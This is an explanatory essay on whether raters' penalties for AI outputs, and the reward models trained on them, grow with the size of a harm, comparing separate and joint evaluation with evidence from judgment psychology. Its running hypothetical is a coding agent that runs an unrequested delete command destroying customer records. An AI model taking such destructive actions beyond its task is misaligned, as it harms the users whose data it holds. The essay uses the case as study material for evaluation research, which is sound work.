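# Joint versus separate evaluation of AI outputs as a test of whether penalties track harm

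## What the test asks and why the way of asking matters

Developers train and assess AI systems using judgments of their outputs by people and other AI models, and a harmful output ordinarily gets a low mark. Joint versus separate evaluation tests whether the mark falls further when the harm is larger. An experimenter prepares two outputs that differ only in the size of their consequences, gives some raters one output and other raters both side by side, and compares how far each group marks the outputs down. The method comes from the psychology of judgment, where researchers have used it since the 1990s to study choices such as hiring a programmer or settling a dispute between neighbours.

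In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software commands, to fix a fault in a program. The agent fixes it but also runs a delete command that nobody requested. The command destroys 10 customer records in one version of the transcript and 1,000 in the other, and the two versions are otherwise identical. Each rater sees only one transcript and scores it from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). Other raters score a harmless baseline, in which the agent fixes the fault and deletes nothing. Suppose the baseline averages 6.0, the 10-record version 2.1 and the 1,000-record version 1.9. The penalty is the baseline's average rating minus the harmful version's, so it is 3.9 points for the small loss and 4.1 for the large one. The harm size, meaning the quantity that the experimenter varies between versions, is 100 times as large in the 1,000-record version,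 but the penalty is only about 5% larger.

Raters might give similar penalties to small and large losses for three reasons. They may penalize the act regardless of its consequences, they may care about the size of the loss but be unable to judge it when they see only one case, or the rating scale may have no room left to show the difference. More than one of these can be true.

### Punishing the act

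An agent that deletes customer data unasked has overstepped, and 2.1 and 1.9 may both be judgments of that overstepping. A retributive penalty, as the term is used here, depends on how wrong the conduct seems, whatever its consequences. A consequence-tracking penalty rises with the harm that the conduct caused or foreseeably risked. Philosophers use "retributive" more broadly, to include penalties that vary with the size of the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, the gravity of a wrong depends on both the magnitude of the harm and the culpability of the wrongdoer, so a retributivist in the ordinary sense can punish a larger loss more.

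Research on legal penalties makes this explanation plausible. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) reviews experiments he ran with Daniel Kahneman and others, and concludes that people are "intuitive retributivists". Participants' outrage at a defendant's conduct predicted how severely they wanted to punish it. Telling them that such conduct was easy or hard to detect did not change the damages they chose, although a penalty designed to deter should be higher when most offenders escape detection. In *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law*, Baron and Ritov asked students, retired judges, economists and others about hypothetical injuries, and found that a penalty's deterrent effect generally did not influence the penalty people thought appropriate.

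Both findings concern deterrence, but a person who does not care about deterrence may still punish a big loss more than a small one. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, asked people eligible for jury service to set punitive damages in dollars, and the degree of harm to the plaintiff strongly affected the awards.

People may also judge machines differently from other people. *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, a Scientific American article by one of the researchers, summarizes a series of experiments this way: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." Judgments of machines depended almost entirely on the harm, while judgments of people depended on both harm and perceived intention. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) bases that conclusion on over 80 experiments. If it carries over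 to transcripts of coding agents, raters' penalties should depend on the number of records lost. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) points the other way, since participants blamed an AI agent less when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. That study compared harm with no harm, so it doesn't show whether 1,000 lost records weigh more than 10. Still, the two results together are a reason not to assume that a flat penalty is retributive.

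### Judging size in isolation

A rater may care how many records the agent destroyed but not know whether 1,000 is a lot, because it could be the whole customer list or a trivial fraction of it. The number has low evaluability, which is psychologists' term for how easily someone can tell, without a comparison, whether a value is large or small.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which this difficulty reversed people's preferences. Participants imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language named KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 on a five-point scale; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw only one candidate would pay the experienced programmer $26,800 on average and the better student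 $32,700. Those who saw both would pay the experienced programmer $33,200 and the better student $31,200. All participants answered the same question about salary, and only the presence of the other candidate differed. They cared about experience, but had trouble judging a count of programs without another count to compare it with. A count of deleted records could be similarly hard to judge on its own.

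### Running out of scale

In the invented example, the baseline is 6.0 on a seven-point scale, so no penalty can exceed 5.0 points. The penalty for the 10-record version is already 3.9 points. A rater who thought the larger loss was only twice as bad would need a penalty of 7.8 points, which is impossible on this scale. This limit, the scale ceiling, can shrink the differences between scores even when raters care about harm size and can judge it well.

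Rubrics in current use leave similarly little room to distinguish between harms. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) includes a 0–100 scale for grading the behaviour of computer-use agents. Its instructions tell the grader to consider the scope of the impact, but any run in which the agent "fully and unambiguously performed harmful behavior" scores 100, and both delete commands fit that description. When language models do the rating, scores can bunch for other reasons. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that model judges often gave preferred responses more than 8 on a 1–10 scale and rejected responses only slightly less, with frequent ties. This crowding is at the favourable end of the scale, where harmful outputs should not be, but it also hides real differences.

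Dollar awards have no upper limit, which may be part of why they reflected harm so clearly. But the open scale also makes awards inconsistent. According to Sunstein, groups that agree on a "six" for outrage might award $1 million, $10 million or $100 million, because nobody has told them what a given sum should mean.

### Separate and joint evaluation

All three explanations predict the same flat scores from raters who each see one transcript, so more raters of that kind would not help to choose between them. The test therefore changes what the rater sees. In separate evaluation, a rater judges one output without seeing the other version. In joint evaluation, a rater sees both versions side by side and judges them together. If the side-by-side raters penalise the 1,000-record version much more heavily, they do have a view about size that the isolated scores failed to register. (They may also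 have guessed what the experimenter hoped to find, which is a problem in its own right.)

Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum. Someone who rates the 10-record transcript on Monday and the 1,000-record transcript on Tuesday sees one at a time, but may remember the first and partly compare the second with it. Evaluation is purely separate only if each person sees a single version.

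Research on AI models as judges uses different terms for nearly the same distinction. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) contrasts pointwise scoring, where the judge gives a single response an absolute score, with pairwise ranking, which it describes as central to collecting preferences. Pointwise scoring is separate evaluation. Pairwise ranking is narrower than joint evaluation, because a rater who sees two outputs together can score each one as well as say which is better.

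### From ratings to a training signal

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used the usual procedure on a small scale to collect both kinds of judgment on the same material. A language model wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. Under the rating protocol, annotators scored each response alone from 1 to 7, based on its accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and their overall impression. Under the ranking protocol, they saw two responses to the same instruction and chose the better one or declared them equal. Each choice was recorded as a pairwise preference label. People annotated some of the data, but another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, annotated most of it.

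Nobody can rate every output a system will produce, so developers use the collected judgments to train a reward model, which takes a single output and returns a numerical score. With ratings, the reward model learns to reproduce the annotator's number. With preference labels, it learns to score the chosen response above the rejected one, and Bansal and colleagues left out pairs that annotators had called equal. In their study, the language model wrote several responses to an instruction and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. Developers can also use the scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

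When Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into rankings, these disagreed with the preferences that annotators gave directly on 58% of pairs for human annotators and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The figures count ties as disagreements, so they include pairs with equal ratings but a clear preference, and a coarse seven-point scale will produce many of these. The responses also differed in general quality rather than in the size of a harm. Even so, a developer who switches between ratings and direct preferences should not expect to train on the same opinions.

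If the ratings don't track the size of the harm, a reward model that reproduces them won't either, and training gives the system no more reason to avoid a large harm than a small one. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that an agent must choose between two ways of fixing the fault. The first has a 2% chance of destroying 1,000 records, and the second has a 3% chance of destroying 10. The expected losses are 20 records and 0.3 records. With penalties of 4.1 points for destroying 1,000 records and 3.9 for destroying 10, the expected penalties are about 0.08 and 0.12 points. Training on these penalties therefore favours the first option, even though it destroys about 67 times as many records on average.

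There is a good case for a flat penalty when training can remove an act altogether. If a developer wants the agent never to run an unrequested delete command, a stiff flat penalty discourages the command whether it deletes 10 records or 1,000. If the agent could not have known how many records the command would reach, the difference is luck, and it is not obvious that training should respond to luck. The case is weaker for an agent whose ordinary work always involves some risk of damage and which can often find out how much is at stake before it acts. The training signal then has to rank risks by the size of the harm as well as its probability, and a flat penalty ranks them by probability alone.

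### How far the evidence reaches

A search of preprints and the open web in October 2026 found no study that runs the complete test on AI outputs, with separate and joint raters judging versions that differ only in the size of the harm. The search was not exhaustive, so such a study may exist. For now, the case for the test relies on research into human judgment and into language models as judges. Two studies come closest to the complete test.

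In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) compared separate and joint evaluation using money instead of harm. They asked language models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Two of the models answered in three conditions: each sum in its own prompt, each sum with the model's earlier ratings in view, and all the sums together in one prompt. The researchers fitted an exponent to the ratings, where 1 means the strength of the rating grows in proportion to the sum and 0 means it does not grow at all. The exponents were about 0.16–0.20 for isolated sums, 0.34–0.56 with earlier ratings in view and 0.87–0.98 for sums rated together. At an exponent of 0.2, a sum ten times as large gets a rating about 1.6 times as strong; at 0.9, the rating is about eight times as strong. The same models' ratings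 therefore looked nearly unaffected by the size of the sum or nearly proportional to it, depending on how the researchers presented the sums. No one has tested whether the models would follow the same pattern when marking down another system's output.

The nearest work with human raters is Müller (2025), *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. In her first experiment, 33 participants watched sequences of ten images in which an AI system had supposedly highlighted every person near a railway track, and rated from 0 to 100 how well it had done its job. Müller had in fact made the highlights by hand. Flawless sequences averaged 95.0. The average fell to 68.9 when the system missed someone in two of the ten images, and to 55.5 when it missed someone in three. It fell no further with more misses, averaging 56.1 for four to nine images and 57.8 for all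 ten.

The same participants responded strongly to danger. When the system missed a person who was harder to see, the rating was 36.3 if that person was on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 if they were far away and clear of the tracks, even though the instructions had said that the system could not take such risks into account. So the ratings changed little with how often the system failed but a lot with what the failure might lead to. Neither quantity is harm size in the sense of the test, since the first counts repetitions of an error and the second mixes the chance of a collision with the visible layout of the scene. Each participant also rated 48 sequences in a row, which is neither purely separate evaluation nor joint evaluation.

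Other studies vary severity in ways that change more than the size of the harm. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people's 0–100 harm ratings rose with the level of harm the researchers had built into each item (a correlation of 0.59), but the items were prompts, not outputs. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) assigned 602 people to separate groups that read about either a serious harm (falsified financial information) or a minor one (a filing error that made extra work). The conduct therefore changed along with the damage, and the study was about the responsibility of the human in the team. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three language models graded the actions of AI agents on a defined severity scale, and each matched the reference grade more than 85% of the time. But the scale ranks kinds of action, so two delete commands of the same kind could get the same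 grade even if one destroyed far more records.

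## Building the outputs and measuring the penalty

To test whether penalties track harm, an experimenter needs outputs that differ in the size of the harm but in nothing else a rater might penalize, such as dishonesty.

### Writing the transcripts

The experimenter starts with the harmless baseline. In the invented example, the agent finds the faulty line, corrects it, runs the program's tests and sends a closing message. To make the harmful version, the experimenter copies this transcript and adds the unrequested delete command, the computer's reply, and a sentence about the deletion in the closing message. The baseline needs a harmless command of about the same length in the same place, such as one that lists the files in a folder. Otherwise raters may mark the harmful version down partly for being longer.

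The experimenter then changes only the number of records. The printed line gives a count, 10 or 1,000, because listing every deleted record would make one transcript far longer than the other. The closing message uses the same words in both versions, so that the agent doesn't apologise for the large loss and mention the small one in passing. Both transcripts should also make clear that no backup exists. Otherwise, a rater might assume that a company keeps copies of 1,000 customer records but not of 10, and would then be comparing a recoverable loss with a permanent one.

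Contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as preventing an oil spill, have a similar problem. The answers often change little with the size of the good, and Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collected 13 proposed explanations. One is that people think a larger good is less likely to materialise, so the survey varies perceived probability as well as size. Another is that the survey describes the good vaguely. They cite a meta-analysis in which answers varied more with size when surveys gave absolute quantities, which is a reason to give the number of lost records instead of calling the loss "small" or "large". Critics of these surveys think the answers change little because people are inherently insensitive to the size of what they are valuing. Lopes and Kipperberg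 count Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, among those who blame poor survey design instead. If penalties changed little with harm across badly matched transcripts, the result would be open to the same dispute.

Two sizes are enough to calculate a slope, but showing whether the response levels off requires at least three. Sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 records suit the example because each is ten times the one before. With evenly spaced sizes (10, 505 and 1,000), the first increase would be about fiftyfold and the second less than twofold.

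### Checking that nothing else has changed

Even carefully written outputs need to be checked. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this when testing language models as judges of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. The researchers made small edits to sentences, some meant to change the correct verdict and others to preserve it. One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had not changed and the style and length had not drifted. Three people then judged each pair without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the researchers dropped any type of edit on which agreement fell below 0.75.

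Some supposedly neutral padding failed this check because the model had added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which make claims of their own. In 67.4% of the first 46 padded pairs, most annotators thought one sentence claimed more than the other. Rewriting the instructions three times did not solve the problem, but an automatic filter for a fixed list of such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%.

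Length needs to be matched in both directions. Chen and colleagues examined RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, whose builders tried to control for length by keeping preferred responses no longer than rejected ones. As a result, picking the shorter response gave the right answer on 59.7% of pairs.

For the coding agent, a line-by-line text comparison can confirm that only the count differs. To find out whether the count changes raters' impression of the agent, the experimenter can show each version to a separate group of people who take no further part, and ask how polite, well-intentioned and careful the agent seems. A pair that differs in something irrelevant, such as the name of the database table, is also worth including, because a judge that changes its verdict indiscriminately would otherwise look sensitive. Chen and colleagues likewise measured responses to edits that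 should make no difference.

### Foreseeable harm and lucky harm

The invented example does not yet specify whether the agent knew how many records it was about to destroy. The experimenter has to decide this, because it changes what a larger penalty means.

In a foreseeable-harm design, the agent counts the matching records, the count appears in the transcript, and the agent deletes them anyway. In a lucky-harm design, the agent has the same information and runs the same command in both transcripts, but the number of records it deletes depends on whether an overnight import has finished. The agent can't know this, and the count appears only after the deletion. An experimenter who shows the count before the deletion in one version and after it in the other has mixed the two designs, and nobody can interpret the difference in scores.

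The two designs need different checks on apparent carelessness. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery distinguish foresight (knowing that a harm will occur), recklessness (being aware of a substantial probability of it) and negligence (not being aware of a risk when one should have been). An agent that reads "1,000 matching records" and goes ahead has knowingly accepted a larger loss than one that reads "10", so it will rightly seem more careless. In this design, the experimenter needs only to hold other signs of care constant, such as whether the agent skipped a request for confirmation.

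When luck determines the harm, the agent should seem equally careless in both transcripts. Kneer and Machery note that criminal law and most ethical theories judge negligence by the risk at the time of acting, which is identical in both transcripts. But they found that people who saw only one case judged the same conduct more negligent when it ended badly. After collecting the scores, an experimenter should therefore ask raters how likely a large loss seemed when the agent acted. If their answers rise with the count, they may be penalising a risk they inferred from the outcome.

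A penalty should grow with foreseeable harm mainly because the agent can act on it. An agent that has read the count can stop, and a graded penalty gives it more reason to stop at 1,000 than at 10. This argument does not support a heavier penalty for bad luck. When two transcripts differ only in luck, the agent faces the same choice with the same information in both, so no training signal could teach it to delete in one and hold back in the other.

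A different argument for penalising losses that the agent could not foresee is that raters often can't see how risky an action was, but its results over many runs will reveal the risk. If a command usually destroys 10 records and occasionally 1,000, its average penalty will reflect both outcomes. But that average will match the expected loss only if the penalty for each outcome is proportional to the loss. A larger penalty for the unlucky run also would not show that the agent behaved worse in that run.

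### From ratings to an exponent

In symbols, the penalty for a harm of size h is

P(h) = baseline rating − rating at harm h

The proportionality exponent between a smaller harm h₁ and a larger harm h₂ is

[ln P(h₂) − ln P(h₁)] / [ln h₂ − ln h₁]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the formula compares the growth of the penalty with the growth of the harm. For a harm 100 times as large, an exponent of 1 means a penalty 100 times as large, 0.5 means a penalty 10 times as large, and 0 means no change. With three or more sizes, the exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms, and the experimenter should also calculate it for each step separately.

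The next set of results, also invented, uses whole-number ratings on the 1–7 scale to keep the arithmetic simple. The baseline is again 6.

| Mode | Rating, 10 records | Rating, 1,000 records | Penalties | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 3 | 2 | 3 and 4 | ln(4/3) / ln 100 ≈ 0.06 |
| Joint | 4 | 1 | 2 and 5 | ln(5/2) / ln 100 ≈ 0.20 |

Raters who see both transcripts penalize the small loss less and the large loss more. The exponent roughly triples but is still far from 1.

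The calculation assumes that each one-point drop in rating, whether from 6 to 5 or from 2 to 1, represents the same amount of badness, and that the baseline represents none. Raters may not use the scale that way. If they reserve a rating of 1 for disasters, so that the last step counts double, the joint penalties are 2 and 6 and the exponent is about 0.24. If the baseline had been 7, the same joint ratings would give penalties of 3 and 6 and an exponent of about 0.15. Experimenters should therefore use the same baseline for every condition and publish the raw ratings with the exponents.

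### The ceiling in numbers

The maximum penalty on this scale is 5 points. If ratings are whole numbers and both versions get some penalty, the minimum is 1 point, so the exponent cannot exceed ln 5 / ln 100, or about 0.35. Penalties on this scale therefore cannot be strictly proportional to harm.

The practical limit is usually lower, because few raters would take only one point off for destroying 10 customer records. If raters take 3 points off for the small loss, as in the separate condition, the exponent can't exceed ln(5/3) / ln 100, or about 0.11. In the joint condition, raters took 2 points off for the small loss, which limits the exponent to 0.20. They gave the large loss the lowest possible rating, so the scores don't show whether they would have taken more points off if the scale had allowed it.

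Averages can include fractions of a point, but this helps very little. Strictly proportional penalties would have to average, for example, 5 points and 0.05 points, so 19 raters in 20 would deduct nothing for the destruction of 10 records. A 0–100 scale with a baseline of 95 raises the theoretical limit to 0.99, but the limit falls back to 0.34 if raters deduct 20 points for the small loss.

### Open-ended scales

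An open-ended scale removes the ceiling on ratings. *National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985) describes a 1977 survey for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics in which 60,000 people used such a scale. The survey assigned a seriousness of 10 to a reference case, the theft of a bicycle parked on the street. Respondents were to give 20 to a crime that seemed twice as serious, 40 to one four times as serious, and so on without limit. Each person rated 25 crimes from a list of 204.

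Several crimes on the list differ only in size. Stealing property worth $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 from outside a building scored 1.7, 3.6, 6.9 and 10.9. The exponent across the whole range is about 0.27. It falls from 0.33 for the first tenfold increase to 0.20 for the last, so the response levels off even though the scale has no upper limit.

An open-ended scale also has drawbacks. Answers can vary as widely as jurors' dollar awards do, and Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade report in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?* (1999) that dollar answers vary more than other measures of the same attitude. They also list insensitivity to scope as a feature of dollar answers, so removing the ceiling allows answers to reflect size but doesn't guarantee that they will. Wolfgang and colleagues summarised their answers with geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous numbers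 but can't include zeros.

The reference case also gives every rater something to compare the output with, so evaluation is no longer purely separate. For the coding agent, a suitable reference might be an agent that reformats a file it wasn't asked to touch. An agent that deletes 50 records would be a poor choice, because raters would then make the comparison that separate evaluation is meant to prevent.

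Comparisons can matter even on an open-ended scale. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, a bomb that slightly injured 20 people scored lower (30.5) than one that slightly injured one person (33.0). The researchers suggest that people who rated the first crime may not have had the second to compare it with.

### Separating the act from the loss

The crime scores also show that the size of a loss can have a much smaller proportional effect when the act is serious. Raising the amount taken in a simple theft from $10 to $1,000 increased the score from 1.7 to 6.9, an exponent of about 0.30. The same increase in a gunpoint robbery where the victim was shot and hospitalized raised the score from 17.9 to 21.0, an exponent of about 0.03. Respondents still noticed the money, but the shooting accounted for most of the score, so the extra $990 made little difference to the ratio.

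An unrequested delete command may have the same effect. If raters take 3 points off for the command itself, the exponent will be low even if they care about every lost record. To separate the two parts of the penalty, the experimenter can add a transcript in which the agent runs the same unrequested command but it matches no records. The experimenter can then subtract the penalty for this harmless command from the other penalties and calculate a second exponent on the remainder.

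The survey includes such a case. A bomb exploding in a public building scored 24.5 when it injured no one, 43.9 when it killed one person, and 72.1 when it killed 20. Between one death and 20, the exponent is about 0.17 on the full scores and about 0.30 after subtracting 24.5 from each. It makes sense to report both, because the first describes the response to the whole crime and the second describes the response to the deaths.

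### Asking how many small harms equal a large one

Instead of using a scale, the experimenter can also ask how many outputs like the one that destroyed 10 records would together be as bad as the one that destroyed 1,000. If badness is strictly proportional to the number of records destroyed, the answer is 100. An answer of N corresponds to an exponent of ln N / ln 100, so 10 gives 0.5 and 1 gives 0.

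Wolfgang and colleagues started from a similar problem. National crime statistics at the time gave 100 extra pocket-pickings the same weight as 100 extra murders, and the survey was meant to find out how much more the murders should count.

The question has no ceiling and is easy to understand, but it works only in joint evaluation, and it draws so much attention to the numbers that raters may guess what the study is about. Using it also means assuming that the badness of separate incidents adds up. One hundred small deletions involve 100 unrequested commands, compared with one for a single large deletion. Suppose a rater counts every lost record equally and considers the command itself as bad as losing 90 records. Each small incident then counts as 100 (10 records plus 90 for the command) and the large one as 1,090 (1,000 plus 90), so the rater answers about 11, which looks like an exponent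 of only 0.52. To ask about the loss alone, the experimenter should specify that the number of commands does not count. Even then, some raters will see 100 incidents as evidence of a persistent fault and worry about that too.

### How much response is enough

Penalties can track harm in three senses, from weakest to strongest. Ordering requires only that the larger harm get the larger penalty. A graded response requires the penalty to keep rising as the harm grows, so that losing 1,000 records gets a noticeably larger penalty than losing 100, and losing 100 a noticeably larger one than losing 10. Strict proportion requires an exponent of 1, meaning that ten times the harm gets ten times the penalty. The available measures differ in which of these senses they can test.

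| Measure | Ordering | Graded response | Strict proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the worse of two outputs | Yes | No | No |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | Yes, unless both versions score 1 | Yes, with three or more sizes and room on the scale | No, if the harms differ a hundredfold |
| Open-ended scale | Yes | Yes, with three or more sizes | Yes |
| Equivalence question | Yes | Yes, with three or more sizes | Yes, if separate harms add up |

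Researchers who study valuation surveys have argued for decades about how much answers should change with the size of what is being valued. *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012) points out that the standard test establishes only whether the response to size is statistically significant, not whether it is large enough. The test can also miss real differences in small samples. When Lopes and Kipperberg asked four groups of Norwegians what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes, only the answers for the largest spill (1,869 kroner) and the smallest (1,086 kroner) differed significantly from each other. But with enough raters, even an exponent of 0.06 would pass the test.

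Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed measuring the strength of the response with scope elasticity, the percentage change in what people would pay divided by the percentage change in the good. Values of 0 and 1 mean the same as for the proportionality exponent. There is no agreed minimum elasticity. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found elasticities between 0.13 and 0.58 for renewable energy in Norway, considered them plausible, and rejected a proposed cut-off of 0.2 as ad hoc. They also quote an expert panel convened by a US government agency. The panel first asked for an "adequate" response but later said "plausible" would have been a better word, because the decision was a judgment call that depended on context.

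Even if the field had settled on 0.2, the figure would not transfer directly. Dugstad and colleagues calculate elasticity by dividing each change by the average of its two values, which gives much higher results than logarithms do over a hundredfold range. In the invented example, their method gives 0.15 instead of 0.06 for separate ratings and 0.44 instead of 0.20 for joint ones. Limited household budgets are also a good reason for payments to level off, but a rater gives up nothing by marking an output down. Penalties strictly proportional to the number of records are not obviously right either, since losing the last copy of a whole customer list could do more than 100 times the damage of losing 1% of it.

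A more useful standard is the exponent needed for training to favour the right choices. In the earlier choice between a 2% chance of destroying 1,000 records and a 3% chance of destroying 10, training favours the second option only if the penalty for the large loss is more than 1.5 times the penalty for the small one. That requires an exponent above about 0.09, which the joint ratings in the example meet and the separate ratings don't. If the choice is between a 1% chance of destroying 1,000 records and a 50% chance of destroying 10, the second option still loses fewer records on average (5 against 10), but training favours it only if the penalties differ by a factor of more than 50. That requires an exponent above 0.85, which no pair of whole-number penalties on the seven-point scale can produce. An experimenter who knows what risks the agent will face can calculate the required exponent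 before collecting any ratings.

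## Collecting ratings of one output at a time

A rater who sees a single transcript still has to compare it with something, even if only other software mistakes that come to mind. In separate evaluation, the experimenter does not supply that comparison, so the ratings depend partly on what raters already know and partly on what they infer from the instructions and rating scale.

### Why a number can carry little weight on its own

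Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger, torn dictionary. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the smaller, intact dictionary. The difference in separate evaluation was weak (p = 0.1), but the reversal between joint and separate evaluation was highly significant.

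According to Hsee, a student who sees only the larger dictionary can't tell whether 20,000 entries is good, because they don't know how many entries music dictionaries usually have. But anyone can see that a torn cover is worse than an intact one, so the student's offer depends mainly on the cover. When the student sees both dictionaries, they can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other, and the number of entries begins to affect the offer. The comparison adds less to the cover's influence because the cover was already easy to judge. The evaluability hypothesis is the general claim that an attribute with no known range or norm has less influence in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, relative to an attribute that people can judge on its own.

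A number can be hard to judge even if it is exact and everyone understands the unit. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room in an unfamiliar country costs $50 a night. The traveller knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a room there. A rater who reads that an agent destroyed 1,000 customer records has much the same difficulty judging how bad the loss is. Hsee and colleagues note that people often find yes-or-no attributes easy to judge in isolation, and whether anyone requested the delete command is one such attribute. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a rater who sees only one transcript will mostly penalise the unrequested command, even if the rater also cares about the size of the loss.

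The dictionaries differed in two ways, whereas the two delete transcripts differ only in the number of records. Hsee and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the transcript comparison. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university, from 0 to 10. Each student saw one applicant, who had scored 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar exam, and every student knew that higher scores were better. Some students learned nothing more about the exam, others learned the average score, and a third group learned the worst and best scores.

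| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Among students given no further information, ratings barely depended on the score. The differences were not statistically significant, although with only about 25 students per score the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Students who knew the average rated scores above it higher than scores below it, but made little distinction within each half. Those who knew the range distinguished all four scores, and the gap between their highest and lowest average ratings was more than seven times as wide as in the uninformed group. None of these students saw a second applicant. The groups differed in whether they could tell a good score from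 a bad one, and there is no reason to think that one group cared more about exam scores than another.

Hsee's 1996 paper also shows that stating a range can make separate ratings resemble joint ones. Students priced two CD players. One had better sound (0.003% distortion against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Few students knew what a good distortion figure was. Hsee and colleagues report that students who saw both players offered $228 for the one with better sound and $204 for the one that held more discs, while students who saw only one offered $212 for the first or $256 for the second. Hsee then told other students that distortion on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered $222 for the player with better sound in both joint and separate evaluation, and for the other player they offered $186 in joint evaluation and $177 in separate evaluation.

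An experimenter can check whether raters have this difficulty by asking them. In the hiring experiment described earlier, after participants had named a salary, Hsee asked whether they had any idea how good the candidate's grades were and how experienced the candidate was. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), the averages were 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience, which was given as a count of programs. Experimenters could ask a similar question about lost records after the rating, to see whether raters had any sense of what a loss of 1,000 meant.

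### When a larger amount looks worse

Separate evaluation can also lead people to value a smaller amount above a larger one. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee asked students what they would pay for sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, which left 31 usable pieces. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger one, while those who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger. The results were similar for ice cream. In separate evaluation, people offered $2.26 for seven ounces overflowing a five-ounce cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup. In joint evaluation, they offered $1.56 for the seven ounces and $1.85 for the eight.

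Hsee argues that a buyer should care about the number of usable pieces or the amount of ice cream, but that both are hard to judge without another set or cup to compare. The buyer can much more easily notice that some of the set is broken or that the cup isn't full.

The size of a database table could have the same effect as the size of the cup. Suppose one transcript shows the agent deleting all 10 records in a table, and another shows it deleting 1,000 records out of 400,000. Raters who see only one of the transcripts may judge the loss by the share of the table deleted, so the smaller loss could get the larger penalty. To avoid this, the experimenter should give the table the same total size in both transcripts or leave the total out.

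Knowledge of the subject should reduce the problem. Hsee expects that people in the ice cream business, who know what eight ounces is worth, would be less swayed by the cup. Similarly, database administrators may respond more to the number of lost records than the general public does, even when they see only one transcript. Recording each rater's experience would let researchers compare the two groups.

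According to Hsee, joint evaluation is better for identifying which option is objectively more valuable, but separate evaluation often better predicts how satisfied a buyer will be, because the buyer will usually own only one option and will not compare it with the other. This defence of separate evaluation is weaker for harm. A business owner who loses 1,000 records may also have nothing to compare the loss with, but the number of customers affected is the same however the owner feels.

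### When each version brings different comparisons to mind

The cases that a rater silently compares an output with are the rater's reference set. Even when raters have definite reference sets, their ratings can be hard to compare, because the two versions can bring different sets to mind. Someone who reads about 10 lost records might think of everyday clerical slips, most of which are less serious. Someone who reads about 1,000 might think of data breaches in the news, where the losses run into millions. Both might call the loss "moderately severe" and yet agree, if asked, that losing 1,000 records is worse.

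The best-known demonstration of this problem is Birnbaum's *How to show that 9 > 221* (1999). Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group rated 9 and another rated 221, and the average rating for 9 was higher. He suggested that 9 brings to mind single-digit numbers, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

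Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment and found that this explanation was wrong for 9 and 221. With Birnbaum's scale and instructions, they got his result, with averages of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. But when they replaced the numbered scale with an unnumbered slider, the order reversed, with averages of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221 after conversion to the same units. If the two numbers had brought such different reference sets to mind, the slider should have made no difference. In a second experiment, 9 again averaged higher on the 1–10 scale, at 6.03 to 4.31 for 221, but on a scale from 1 to 1,000, 9 averaged about 29 and 221 about 218.

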